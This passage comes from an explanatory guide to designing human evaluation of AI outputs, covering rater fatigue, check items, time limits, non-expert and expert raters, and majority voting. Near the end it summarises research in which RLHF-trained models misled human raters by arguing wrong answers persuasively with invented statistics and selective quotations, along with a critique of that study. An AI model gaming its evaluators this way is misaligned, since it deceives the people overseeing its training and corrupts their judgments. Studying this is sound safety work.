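The evidence favours a simple rule: raters should report what they can see or look up, and analysts should work out the causes. An analyst here is anyone who can examine many outputs together and has access to the system, including its instructions and search results. For the tax assistant, the work could go like this:

1. A rater says how far the user could get with the answer today. If she would get stuck or file wrongly, the rater marks the sentence responsible or reports what is missing.
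2. The rater chooses a visible fault from a short list, such as "wrong date or amount" or "missing step", and corrects the text if they know the right answer.
3. An analyst collects the marked answers and looks for patterns. Suppose that 31 of 40 wrong deadlines turn out to be last year's. No single rater could have known that from one answer.
4. The analyst checks possible causes against the system's records, for example by looking at whether the search tool returned an old page.
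5. The developer fixes the suspected cause, and new raters answer the outcome item without knowing which answers came from the repaired system.

The last step matters because a plausible diagnosis can still be wrong. If the old page was the cause, the number of wrong deadlines should fall once the search tool stops returning it.

Developers have good reasons to make exceptions for people who know the system well, such as LivePerson's maintainers. They can give these experts an optional box for suspected causes, separate from the other items, and keep the answers out of the reward model's training data. After a few months, they can compare fixes based on the experts' suggestions with fixes that analysts chose without them. If the experts' fixes work more often, their diagnoses are worth paying for.

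## Limiting rater fatigue and careless answers

A rater who catches a wrong tax deadline at nine in the morning may miss the same mistake at noon because she is tired, bored, short of time, or paid too little to bother looking up the date. A break would help if she is tired, but not if the time limit is too short, so a designer needs to know why answers are getting worse.

### Four causes of careless answers

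Raters can fail to check a deadline in a tax answer for different reasons. A tired rater wants to check it but can't concentrate as well as before. A bored rater could concentrate, but she stops reading closely because the fiftieth tax answer looks so much like the first forty-nine. A rater under time pressure would check the deadline if the timer allowed it. A rater with little incentive has the time and energy to check, but she earns the same either way.

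All four causes lead to satisficing, so their effects are similar. Raters answer faster, choose the same option repeatedly, write shorter comments, and judge by length or tone, which they can see at a glance. The causes differ more in when these effects appear than in which ones appear.

| Cause | When answers get worse | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Gradually over a session, with some recovery after a break | Shorter sessions, breaks |
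| Boredom | Gradually over a run of similar outputs, with some recovery when the task changes | More varied outputs, fewer items |
| Time pressure | From the first output, and most on long ones | Longer limits, shorter outputs |
| Low incentive | From the first output, wherever checking takes work | Pay that rewards care, check items |

These patterns are reasonable guesses, because survey researchers often treat the causes together. For example, *The Effect of Question Positioning on Data Quality in Web Surveys* (Neuert, 2024) mentions boredom, tiredness and annoyance together as reasons people take shortcuts in long questionnaires.

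One common shortcut is to pick the first acceptable option, an idea that *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions* credits to Krosnick's 1991 work on satisficing. This shortcut is another reason to randomise the order of reasons on a thumbs-down menu.

### What happens late in a questionnaire

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people that a web questionnaire would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They showed blocks of related questions in random order, so the same question came early for some people and late for others. Answers given later in the questionnaire were faster, shorter and more uniform.

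*Surely Shorter is Better?* found that 75% of people started a questionnaire when told it would take 10 minutes, compared with 65% when told 20 minutes and 62% when told 30. A long rating task may likewise deter some people from starting, leaving an unusual group of raters.

Faster answers aren't necessarily worse, since people also speed up with practice. Peytchev and Peytcheva (2017), in *Reduction of Measurement Error due to Survey Length*, had better evidence of a decline in quality. They analysed 732 people's answers to a web survey that took about 18 minutes. About half reached six questions on diet and exercise after an average of 2.7 minutes, and the others after 10.2 minutes. Each question asked people to rate how much they did something, from 1 ("much less than I should") to 7 ("much more than I should").

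Five of the six averages were significantly lower when the questions came late. The average for eating vegetables, for example, fell from 4.63 to 3.92. The six answers together also explained less of the variation in people's body mass index, 17% when the questions came late compared with 25% when they came early.

People who said they ate more vegetables tended to say they ate fewer sweets, but this correlation also weakened, from −0.29 to −0.15. Some people may not have noticed that the question about sweets, unlike the others, described an unhealthy habit. Tired raters could make the same mistake with a question where a high score is bad, such as "How repetitive is this answer?"

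For AI outputs, the lower averages are more worrying than the weaker correlations, because collecting more ratings won't correct the averages. If raters score everything lower as they tire, a model whose answers usually come late in the session will look worse than it is.

Peytchev and Peytcheva treated the early answers as correct, although the late questions also followed different questions, which could have influenced the answers. The body mass index result makes it more likely that respondents became less careful, but the experiment can't show how much of the change came from fatigue.

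### Less is known about rating AI outputs

There is little direct evidence about fatigue in rating AI outputs. In the hate speech experiment with five layouts, raters used the second label less later in the session, on their second pass through the tweets, but fatigue was only a suspected cause. In Finch and colleagues' pilots, raters agreed much more when they had at most four related labels to watch for, though the groups of raters also differed.

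The effect of output length on raters should be tested separately. Researchers could plant the same error, such as a wrong deadline, in a short and a long version of an answer and compare how often raters find it at the start and end of a session. Without such evidence, a designer can at least calculate the reading time. At 240 words a minute, a rater needs five minutes to read two 600-word answers, not counting time to look anything up.

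The survey results suggest what to watch for, but not how large the effects will be among raters. Raters have more practice than survey respondents and may lose their jobs if they do poor work, but their tasks can be much longer. In Finch and colleagues' study, checking all 16 behaviours in a single conversation took about 26 minutes, longer than Peytchev and Peytcheva's whole survey.

### Time limits and unpaid minutes

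Raters' accounts suggest that time pressure is common. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* describes interviews in the *Guardian* in which many AI workers said they had too little time to produce a considered result. One complained of "vague or incomplete instructions, minimal training, and unrealistic time limits". The SlashGear writer, who had also rated AI outputs, had the same experience with time limits.

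Raters were already complaining about time pressure in 2023, when OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked* quoted a Bloomberg report that Google's contract workers had as little as three minutes to check an answer. In October 2026, Bianet's *Humans in the machine* described a communications expert working on a project for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time for each task, and she and her colleagues received no pay for tasks that ran over.

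*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. It reports that 69% had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those workers said the targets were often too short to do the task accurately. A third frequently skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. The union campaigns for these workers and the sample is small, so the percentages may not apply to raters in general.

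Time limits can lower the hourly pay of raters who work carefully. One worker told Communications Workers of America in an interview that he could have five minutes to review a video lasting up to three hours, and would be paid for only five minutes if he took ten. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, a rater who takes ten minutes on a five-minute task because she looked up a tax deadline still earns only $1.25, so her hourly pay falls to $7.50.

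In December 2024, after a story about raters' expertise and not in response to these complaints, Google told Engadget that ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work (*Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*). But aggregating ratings doesn't help if most raters run out of time before checking the facts.

### Raters who use AI to answer

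Some raters save effort by using a chatbot for their work. In September, Cox (2026) reported in the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing this. He interviewed three such contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which said that projects could include more than 10,000 people.

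One contractor told Cox that colleagues used AI "all the time". Another admitted using it for "a little boost" and said the work had brought no joy. Two of the three contractors had worked for Mercor, a company that supplies raters. Mercor replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them.

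Other raters have described using AI because they feared making mistakes. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* retells interviews from *New Scientist* with people who train AI models. One woman, using the name Carol, said she was terrified of losing her income, so she began asking a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines, and it then became easier to put everything through a chatbot. Clearer guidelines and a chance to correct mistakes might have helped her more than another warning.

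Low pay probably explains only some of the cheating. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, some OpenAI rating assignments reportedly paid over $50 an hour, though these may not be the ones where people used AI.

Ratings that raters get from a chatbot can look better than careless human ones. The comments may be long and fluent, and raters who use the same chatbot will tend to agree with each other. A developer who looks only at comment length and kappa could mistake AI use for an improvement. The ratings would also contain the chatbot's biases, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first, and would cost less if the developer got them directly from an AI judge.

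AI use is also hard to prove. The contractors who review others' work for OpenAI look for signs such as repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. Their instructions forbid AI detection tools as unreliable and advise judging the overall pattern instead of a single clue. The instructions also tell reviewers not to reveal why they suspect someone, since this would make AI use easier to hide. This secrecy is understandable, but it makes it hard for an honest rater who uses many dashes to defend herself. It would be fairer to ask her to explain a few of her ratings before dismissing her.

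A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Sabotage does more damage than guessing. In the first section's example, making one choice in five at random lowered the better answer's share from 73% to about 68%. Reversing one choice in ten would lower it by the same amount.

### Comparing early and late answers

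A designer can detect a decline by mixing check items, which have known answers, with the ordinary items. For the tax assistant, a check item might ask whether the deadline in an answer is correct, when the designer has already looked it up. The designer shuffles all the items separately for each rater, then compares accuracy on the check items in the first and second halves of the session. Without shuffling, accuracy might fall just because the second half contains harder items.

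Suppose 20 raters each answer 20 check items in each half, giving 400 answers per half. They get 90% right in the first half and 84% in the second. If every answer were independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, would be:

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 400 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 400) ≈ 0.024

The fall of 6 percentage points is about 2.5 times the standard error, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1 to 11 points. This looks like fairly good evidence of a decline.

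But answers from the same rater aren't independent. The 20 raters made 40 mistakes in the first half and 64 in the second. Suppose each made two mistakes in the first half, and all 24 extra mistakes came from three raters who made eight more each, perhaps because they had started work late at night. The other 17 raters would then have done no worse in the second half than in the first.

The designer should therefore calculate each rater's own decline and treat it as a single observation. Here, three declines are 40 points and 17 are zero. The average is still 6 points, but the standard deviation of the declines is about 14.7 points, so the standard error is:

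0.147 / √20 ≈ 0.033

The 95% range is now about −1 to 13 points, so the designer can no longer be confident that raters in general get worse. More check items for the same 20 people wouldn't help much, because the main uncertainty is how many people are like those three. The designer needs more raters, and should also talk to the three who struggled.

Two other problems can hide a decline. Raters often improve with practice, which may offset the effect of fatigue, so they should have practice cases before the first half starts. Some raters may also stop early because they are tired, leaving only the most alert in the second half. It's best to compare the halves only for raters who completed both, and to report how many stopped.

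A break at a random point can help identify why raters are inaccurate. If accuracy recovers afterwards, tiredness is a likely explanation, although the break may also have relieved boredom. If raters are inaccurate from the start, especially on long outputs, the designer should check whether the time limit is too short.

Speed alone is a poor test of carelessness. Rettig and Blom (2024) studied whether online panel members read texts of different lengths, and concluded that using fast response times to identify inattentive people is likely to misclassify fast readers. A rater who checks tax answers every day may also need less time than a newcomer. A sudden change in a rater's own speed is better evidence of carelessness than a difference from other raters, but it still only justifies a closer look.

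### Check items that raters can't easily spot

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good check item needs an answer that is clearly correct and the same format as ordinary items. A wrong answer doesn't show carelessness if careful people would split evenly on the item. If the item looks different, raters may concentrate on it and rush through everything else.

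Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of check item with 90 raters on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each rater chose the safer response in each of nine pairs, two of which were check items. For half the raters, the check items looked like ordinary pairs, while the other half saw the same pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. All raters could earn a bonus of half their base pay by getting both check items right.

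The researchers then looked at accuracy on the other seven pairs.

| Kind of check item | Accuracy of raters who passed both | Accuracy of raters who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like an ordinary pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Told raters which response to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The check items that looked ordinary separated careful raters from careless ones slightly better, as expected, but the 4-point difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. Its standard error would be about 5 points even if equal numbers had passed and failed in both groups.

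The check items with instructions were also flawed because they sometimes contradicted the task, which was to choose the safer response. The researchers chose at random which response to name, so the instruction sometimes named the more harmful one. One item told raters to select a response that explained how to hurt an ex-partner on social media. A careful rater could have failed such an item by following the main instructions, which might explain some of the smaller gap. This is a good reason never to let a check item contradict the task.

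The experiment doesn't test whether a bonus makes raters more careful, because both groups could earn the same bonus. The case for bonuses comes from the researchers' mathematical model, in which raters weigh the effort of careful work against the chance of extra money.

In that model, a rater who knows the pass mark works just hard enough to be likely to reach it. This makes luck harder to remove from the bonus, because the variance in who passes shrinks only in proportion to 1 / √(n log n), where n is the number of check items. Going from 25 items to 100 would reduce it by a little over half. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred check items, far more than the two in their experiment.

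### What a check score means

In a simple version of the model, a rater pays attention to a share *a* of the pairs and guesses on the rest. If she always recognises the right answer when she pays attention, the share of check items she gets right is:

a + (1 − a) / 2

In the worked example, a rater who answers 90% of questions correctly is paying attention 80% of the time, and one who answers 84% correctly is paying attention 68% of the time. A small fall in accuracy can mean a larger fall in attention because half of all guesses are right.

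Another version allows for a rater who reads everything but less carefully. It multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry equation by a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as she makes less effort. When the gap is 1, reducing that number to 0.5 lowers her chance of choosing the better answer from 73% to 62%. But with an easy pair, where the gap is 8, she is still right 98% of the time. Very easy check items will catch someone who clicks at random but may miss someone who has only become less careful.

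Liu and colleagues choose check items by using a reward model to find the pairs where it is most certain of the answer. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model agreed with the existing labels on over 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. A drawback is that the better answer in some of these pairs may also be longer or sound more confident, so a rater who judges only by length or tone would pass the check. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts review the selection, and these experts should also look for such pairs.

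For the tax assistant, a useful check item would pair a confident answer that gives the wrong deadline with a cautious answer that gives the right one. The designer should replace check items regularly because raters talk to each other. The designer should also tell raters in advance that some items have known answers.

### Choosing a remedy

Asking each rater fewer questions is the best-supported way to limit fatigue and careless answers. Peytchev and Peytcheva simulated a survey in which each person answers only some of the questions. They took the group that had answered the diet and exercise questions early, deleted the answers of a random third, and used a statistical model to fill the gaps from people's other answers. The resulting means differed from those of the full early group by an average of 0.06 points, compared with 0.39 for the group that answered late.

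This supports giving one group of raters the items on accuracy and another the items on tone, which also limits the halo effect. But the researchers never gave anyone a shorter survey, so they had to assume its answers would be as good as the early answers in the long one. Filling in the missing answers also weakened the relationship with body mass index almost as much as asking the questions late did (18% of the variation explained, or 22% with a different statistical model). A developer who needs to know how accuracy and tone affect the same person's overall opinion should still give some raters all the items.

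Slightly shortening a very long task may not help much. The main experiment in *Surely Shorter is Better?* compared questionnaires of about 50 and 35 minutes in Austria, and only slightly more people responded to the shorter one. No safe maximum is known for rating sessions. In Peytchev and Peytcheva's survey, answers had already changed by the tenth minute, so an hour may be too long. It is better to test this by randomly assigning raters to sessions of 20, 40 or 60 minutes and comparing their accuracy near the end.

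Breaks cost little and are worth trying, especially if accuracy on check items declines within sessions. They work best when they are paid, since raters otherwise have a reason to skip them. Switching to a different kind of output may help just as much if raters are bored.

Showing raters only the passages that differ between two answers can save a lot of reading, but it can also hide shared mistakes. If both answers give the same wrong deadline, neither the rater nor the developer will notice. It's safer to show both answers in full and highlight the differences. Hiding the shared text makes sense when someone has already checked it, for example when the developer compares two edits of an approved answer.

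Raters paid by time rather than per task don't lose money when they stop to look up a deadline. The argument for paying this way relies mainly on raters' accounts and simple arithmetic, and hourly pay doesn't reward accuracy either. For the tax assistant, it would be reasonable to pay raters for all the time they spend, base the expected time per task on how long careful raters take in a trial, and add a small bonus based on several dozen check items. Raters who need longer on a difficult answer should be able to say so without losing pay.

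## Working with raters who are not experts

Raters who are not experts can check some claims if they have enough time, such as a tax deadline that is listed on an official page. Extra time won't help most of them decide whether a dose of medicine is safe for someone with kidney disease, or whether a program will fail on an unusual input. A designer who can't afford experts for every item has to decide which items need them.

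### Matching items to raters

Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, are more likely to judge a text by its form than by its content, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written text. The survey also cites work in which crowd workers could judge some qualities of a text but found it very hard to judge whether it was useful.

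Experts can also miss problems that non-experts would notice. In a 2026 opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam points out that an official knows whether a chatbot has quoted a government rule accurately, while a citizen knows whether the instructions can be followed. An accountant may find a tax explanation clear only because she already knows what it means.

| Item | Who can answer it | When to pass it on |
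|---|---|---|
| Was this explanation easy to follow? | Someone like the intended user | The rater already knows the subject well |
| Did the tone feel patronising? | Someone like the intended user | Rarely |
| Does this deadline match the official page? | Any careful rater who has the page | The page is missing or gives two dates |
| Does this program give the right result for these three inputs? | Anyone who can run it | The program won't start |
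| Will this program work for every valid input? | An experienced programmer | The rater doesn't know the language or the problem |
| Is this dose safe for this patient? | A doctor or pharmacist | The question leaves out the patient's age or other medicines |
| Did this answer solve your problem? | The person who asked | She hasn't tried it yet |

Cai and Li (2025) argue in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. But nobody controls the quality of their ratings. A developer can't plant check items among questions that users write themselves.

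Cai and Li suggest showing users answers from two different models, one usually better than the other. If attentive people choose the stronger model's answer a share μ of the time, a user with attentiveness η should choose it with probability:

1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

If μ is 70%, a user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time has an η of 0.5, and one who chooses it half the time seems to be clicking at random. The developer then keeps only the ratings from attentive users, which filters out random clicking but can't detect a lack of knowledge. A user who consistently believes the stronger model's confident mistakes would count as attentive, while one with unusual needs that the weaker model serves better would seem inattentive.

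### When a rater can't judge

An "I can't judge this" option is more useful if raters who choose it also give a reason. If a rater says "I don't know this subject", the output should go to an expert. If the reason is "I couldn't find a source", a rater with more time may be enough. If it is "The question leaves out something important", the problem should go to whoever writes the instructions, because an expert might be stuck too. The developer can still keep the first rater's answers about clarity and tone.

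Raters will avoid a "can't judge" option if guessing pays better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked raters to judge computer programs. For a verdict given with full confidence, they paid $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong, while an "unsure" answer earned $2. A rater who flipped a coin and claimed to be certain would earn $5 on average, more than twice as much as one who answered "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage unsure answers, and they warn that the confidence ratings shouldn't be read as true probabilities. A developer who wants honest "can't judge" answers should pay for the time raters spend reaching them.

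Even honest raters may not realise that they know too little to judge an answer, so it's safer to send answers on some subjects, such as medication doses, straight to experts.

### The Gemini skipping rule

In December 2024, Google reportedly stopped some raters of its Gemini models, who worked for the outsourcing company GlobalLogic, from skipping prompts outside their field. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a rater without a scientific background could previously skip.

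The earlier guidelines told raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. According to Engadget's summary of a TechCrunch report, the new guidelines said, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms. One contractor objected, having thought the point of skipping was to give the task to someone better.

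Google replied that raters give feedback on style, format and other factors as well as content. A spokesperson said the new wording wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters were judging only the parts they understood. The company also pointed to its new FACTS Grounding benchmark, which checks whether answers are accurate according to the material supplied with the question.

Google has a point that raters can judge style and format without expertise in the subject. A rater who knows nothing about cardiology can still see that an answer is one long, unbroken block of text. If everyone skips difficult prompts, nobody reports such faults. Raters can also abuse a skip button to avoid long tasks.

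The contractor is right about accuracy, though, and the new rule protects it only if the form has separate items for the parts a rater does and doesn't understand. With a single overall score, she can't leave accuracy out. Her note helps only if someone uses it to exclude her verdict on the facts or find an expert. She may also misjudge which parts she understands, since "take two tablets with food" is easy to read but could be dangerous advice. The benchmark doesn't solve this either, because a cardiology question may come with no material to check the answer against.

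A better rule would have been to require ratings of clarity and format from everyone and send the medical items to someone qualified.

### What untrained raters looked at in 2021

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowd workers to judge whether people or machines had written short stories, news articles and recipes. Each worker read five texts. Workers who saw texts by GPT-2, an early language model, were right 57.9% of the time, while those who saw texts by its successor, GPT-3, were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Both groups chose "definitely" rather than "possibly" about half the time, so the GPT-3 group was about as confident despite being less accurate.

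The researchers also analysed 150 of the workers' explanations from the GPT-3 task. About 47% of the features they mentioned were about form, such as spelling or style, and 25% were about content. Some workers took a feature such as formal language as a sign of a human author, while others took it as a sign of a machine.

This experiment tested whether people could identify a text's author, not whether they could judge its quality. It had no expert group, and perhaps nobody could have done much better with the GPT-3 recipes. But it suggests that untrained raters look at grammar and style even when these are of little help.

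Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared story ratings from crowd workers with ratings from experts, in this case English teachers. According to the summary in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), when each group rated human and machine stories separately, the teachers clearly preferred the human ones and the crowd workers showed no preference. In the 2023 paper's own experiments, teachers also preferred human stories on every quality except grammar, where the difference was less clear. A developer who had asked only crowd workers could have concluded that the old models wrote as well as people.

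### What untrained raters miss in 2026

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a newer, much better model and in a more serious setting. It studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit. A reply could soothe the writer, offer another way to see the situation, or endorse the writer's view of what happened and who was to blame. Endorsement can be appropriate, but it can also strengthen a mistaken grievance. The model replied to each post once with no role, once as a friend and once as a therapist.

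Ninety-four adults without clinical training each read one post and its three replies, and about three of them judged each reply. Two raters from a university counselling programme independently judged 60 of the 90 replies. The table compares the two groups. "Caught" means that a majority of the lay raters reported a behaviour that both trained raters had found.

| Behaviour | Reliability of one lay rater | Agreement between trained raters | Caught by lay majority | False alarms by lay majority |
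|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.29 | 0.80 | 86% | 41% |
| Reframing | 0.27 | 0.69 | 67% | 20% |
| Endorsing | 0.08 | 0.40 | 60% | 14% |

(The first two columns use different statistics, so they are only roughly comparable.)

The lay raters missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement. Their helpfulness ratings didn't reveal the problem either. On a scale from 0 to 4, they gave the friend's replies 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78, although the friend endorsed more and reframed less across the full set of about 9,000 replies.

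The trained raters are a weak standard for endorsement because they often disagreed with each other about it. The average lay score and the average trained score for endorsement agreed at 0.41, about as well as the two trained raters agreed with each other. Averaging several people's scores makes high agreement easier to reach, so this doesn't show that the groups are equally skilled. The trained raters had also judged many more replies, so part of their advantage may have come from practice. The evidence for a gap between lay and trained raters is much stronger for soothing, where the trained raters agreed closely.

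*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions, compared crowd workers with AI judges. In the study, 468 crowd workers rated 900 responses. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.320 between a typical worker and the average of the others, and 0.583 between OpenAI's o3 model and the workers' average. When o3 and the workers disagreed, the researchers tended to agree with o3, and suggested that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time.

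*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar pattern across tasks from 14 papers. Agreement with the human coders averaged 0.199 for crowd workers and 0.329 for AI models, though crowd workers agreed with the coders more than the models did in three of the papers. Both averages are low, so the comparison is a better argument against relying on untrained crowds than for trusting the models.

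### Physicians disagree too

Hiring experts doesn't guarantee a clear verdict. In HealthBench, a test of AI answers to health questions, physicians decide whether an answer meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. Two physicians usually judged each case, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

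The physicians agreed 77.5% of the time, but because they judged the criterion met 77% of the time, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. Kappa is therefore only about 0.36. HealthBench's own measure of agreement between physicians is also lower, at 55–75%, probably because it weights the rarer "not met" verdicts and the common "met" ones equally. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

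Differences in how strict the physicians were weren't the main cause of disagreement. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. They split on only 13.4% of cases where medicine itself had no settled answer. A designer can therefore reduce some of the disagreement, for example by telling raters whether a good answer should ask for the patient's age or state what it assumes. But missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would probably remain.

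Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty. This is only weak evidence against matching physicians to cases by specialty, because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician judged. They also couldn't measure how consistent each physician was, because no physician judged the same case twice. They cite earlier research in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

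A single expert's rating is a risky standard for judging other raters. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) uses the median rating of three communication experts instead. It also compares how well crowd workers and AI models agree with the experts to how well the experts agree with each other.

### Researchers judging research

Disagreement was even greater when raters judged how promising an idea was. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals that an AI model had written. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by checking whether researchers in different pairs preferred the same proposal.

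At first, raters agreed with the researcher 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% on judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. The final test contains 92 comparisons, chosen mostly for strong confidence and a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. Estimated agreement on these is 77%.

Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 53% before discussion and 49% after it across all confidence levels. Among strong-confidence judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but the second figure is based on only 65 comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance. Talking may have helped researchers find out which of their opinions were solid, or the filter may have selected easier proposals. The 77% applies to clear cases and shouldn't be taken as the accuracy of safety researchers in general.

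The recorded discussions are more useful for designing rating questions. In 17% of disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. A second reading or a short literature summary could fix these. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Better reading won't settle those disagreements, but the designer could ask about each quality separately, or recruit people who know the technique, as Baig and colleagues recommend.

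The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about 10 minutes per proposal. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that this isn't enough for a considered opinion.

### Why more votes may not help

Developers often ask several non-experts and take the majority verdict. This works if each rater is right more often than wrong and the raters make their mistakes independently. With five raters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

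10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five raters are right. If p is 60%, they add up to a 68% chance that the majority is right. If p is 40%, that chance is only 32%. With 25 raters, the figures become about 85% and 15%, so adding raters makes the majority more accurate when p is above 50% and less accurate when it is below.

Taking a majority vote can make results worse even when raters' average accuracy is above 50%. Suppose half the answers are easy and raters judge 90% of them correctly, while the other half contain persuasive mistakes and raters judge only 30% correctly. The average rater is right 60% of the time. A majority of five is right on 99% of the easy answers and 16% of the persuasive ones, or 58% overall. The developer pays for five times as many ratings and gets slightly worse results, with nearly all the errors now in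 the persuasive answers, where they are hardest to notice.

### Persuasive wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback can produce such mistakes. They had one small model answer questions about long stories and another write programs, then compared each model's outputs before and after RLHF. Thirty-five people recruited online, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

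RLHF made raters more likely to approve the outputs but hardly made the outputs more correct. The table shows how often raters accepted incorrect outputs.

| Task and training signal | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
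| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, raters caught 59% of wrong answers before RLHF and only 35% afterwards. If five such raters had voted independently on equally difficult answers, a majority would have caught about 67% before RLHF and 23% afterwards. In each of the three tests, at least 71% of raters made more mistakes after RLHF, so a few gullible raters don't explain the decline.

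After RLHF, the model's wrong answers were better argued. Before, the model sometimes defended one option and then switched to the other. Afterwards it argued consistently, and it supported wrong answers with invented statistics or well-chosen quotations. Its programs also became harder to read, so raters relied more on running tests, but some wrong programs passed every test the raters wrote. Hosking and colleagues had already found in an experiment that an assertive tone can hide factual errors, but here the evidence and reasoning were misleading too.

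Later work casts doubt on how often ordinary RLHF would cause this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories. The model answering the questions saw only the beginning of each story, and about 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to find the answer, so on those it could only learn to sound right.

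Chandna and colleagues then repeated the second test in the table with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying near 50%. They didn't repeat the human ratings or the other two tests, but they found that many of the programming problems had also been cut short. The original study's first author told them that the missing stories reflected the limited information human judges had in earlier research.

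The critique is convincing about the training, so the original numbers shouldn't be used to predict how much a well-run RLHF project will mislead people. But the raters accepted most of the wrong answers about stories after RLHF, whatever made those answers persuasive.

### Training and qualification

Brief training did little to help Clark and colleagues' crowd workers tell machine text from human text. New groups got either advice on what to look for, three practice examples with explanations, or three pairs of human and machine texts. The practice examples worked best, but raised accuracy only to 55%. The improvement was significant across all the texts together, but not for stories, news or recipes separately.

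Showing raters a text to compare with may help more. Karpinska and colleagues found that crowd workers gave better ratings when they saw a human-written text beside the machine's. For the tax assistant, a designer could show a tax adviser's answer next to the assistant's and tell raters not to mark the assistant's down just for being organised differently.

A qualification test should use the same kind of task as the real items. A test of English or general carefulness can't show whether someone will notice an unsafe dose. Even raters with relevant skills can miss errors. Wen and colleagues required Python experience, but their raters still accepted almost half of the wrong programs from a model trained with RLHF.

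### Time and sources

The stories in the same experiment averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words. At 240 words a minute, reading one would take over 15 minutes, but raters had only three minutes. The correct answers in the dataset came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. Non-experts can therefore answer such questions well when they have time to read, although the groups weren't shown a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

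Giving raters permission to search isn't enough, as Hosking and colleagues' experiment showed. If an AI output states a deadline, for example, a designer can ask raters to paste the sentence from an official page that confirms it. This takes longer but shows whether they looked. Raters who can't find such a sentence should answer "I couldn't confirm this", and the item should go to someone else.

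### Criteria written by experts

An expert can save time by turning her knowledge into criteria that other people apply. A pharmacist, for example, can replace "Is this dose safe?" with "Does the answer tell the user to take no more than the maximum on this label?", which raters can answer without her expertise. If she needs 20 minutes to write criteria for a question and would need 5 minutes to judge each answer herself, the criteria start saving her time from the fifth answer, which is useful for a developer comparing ten models.

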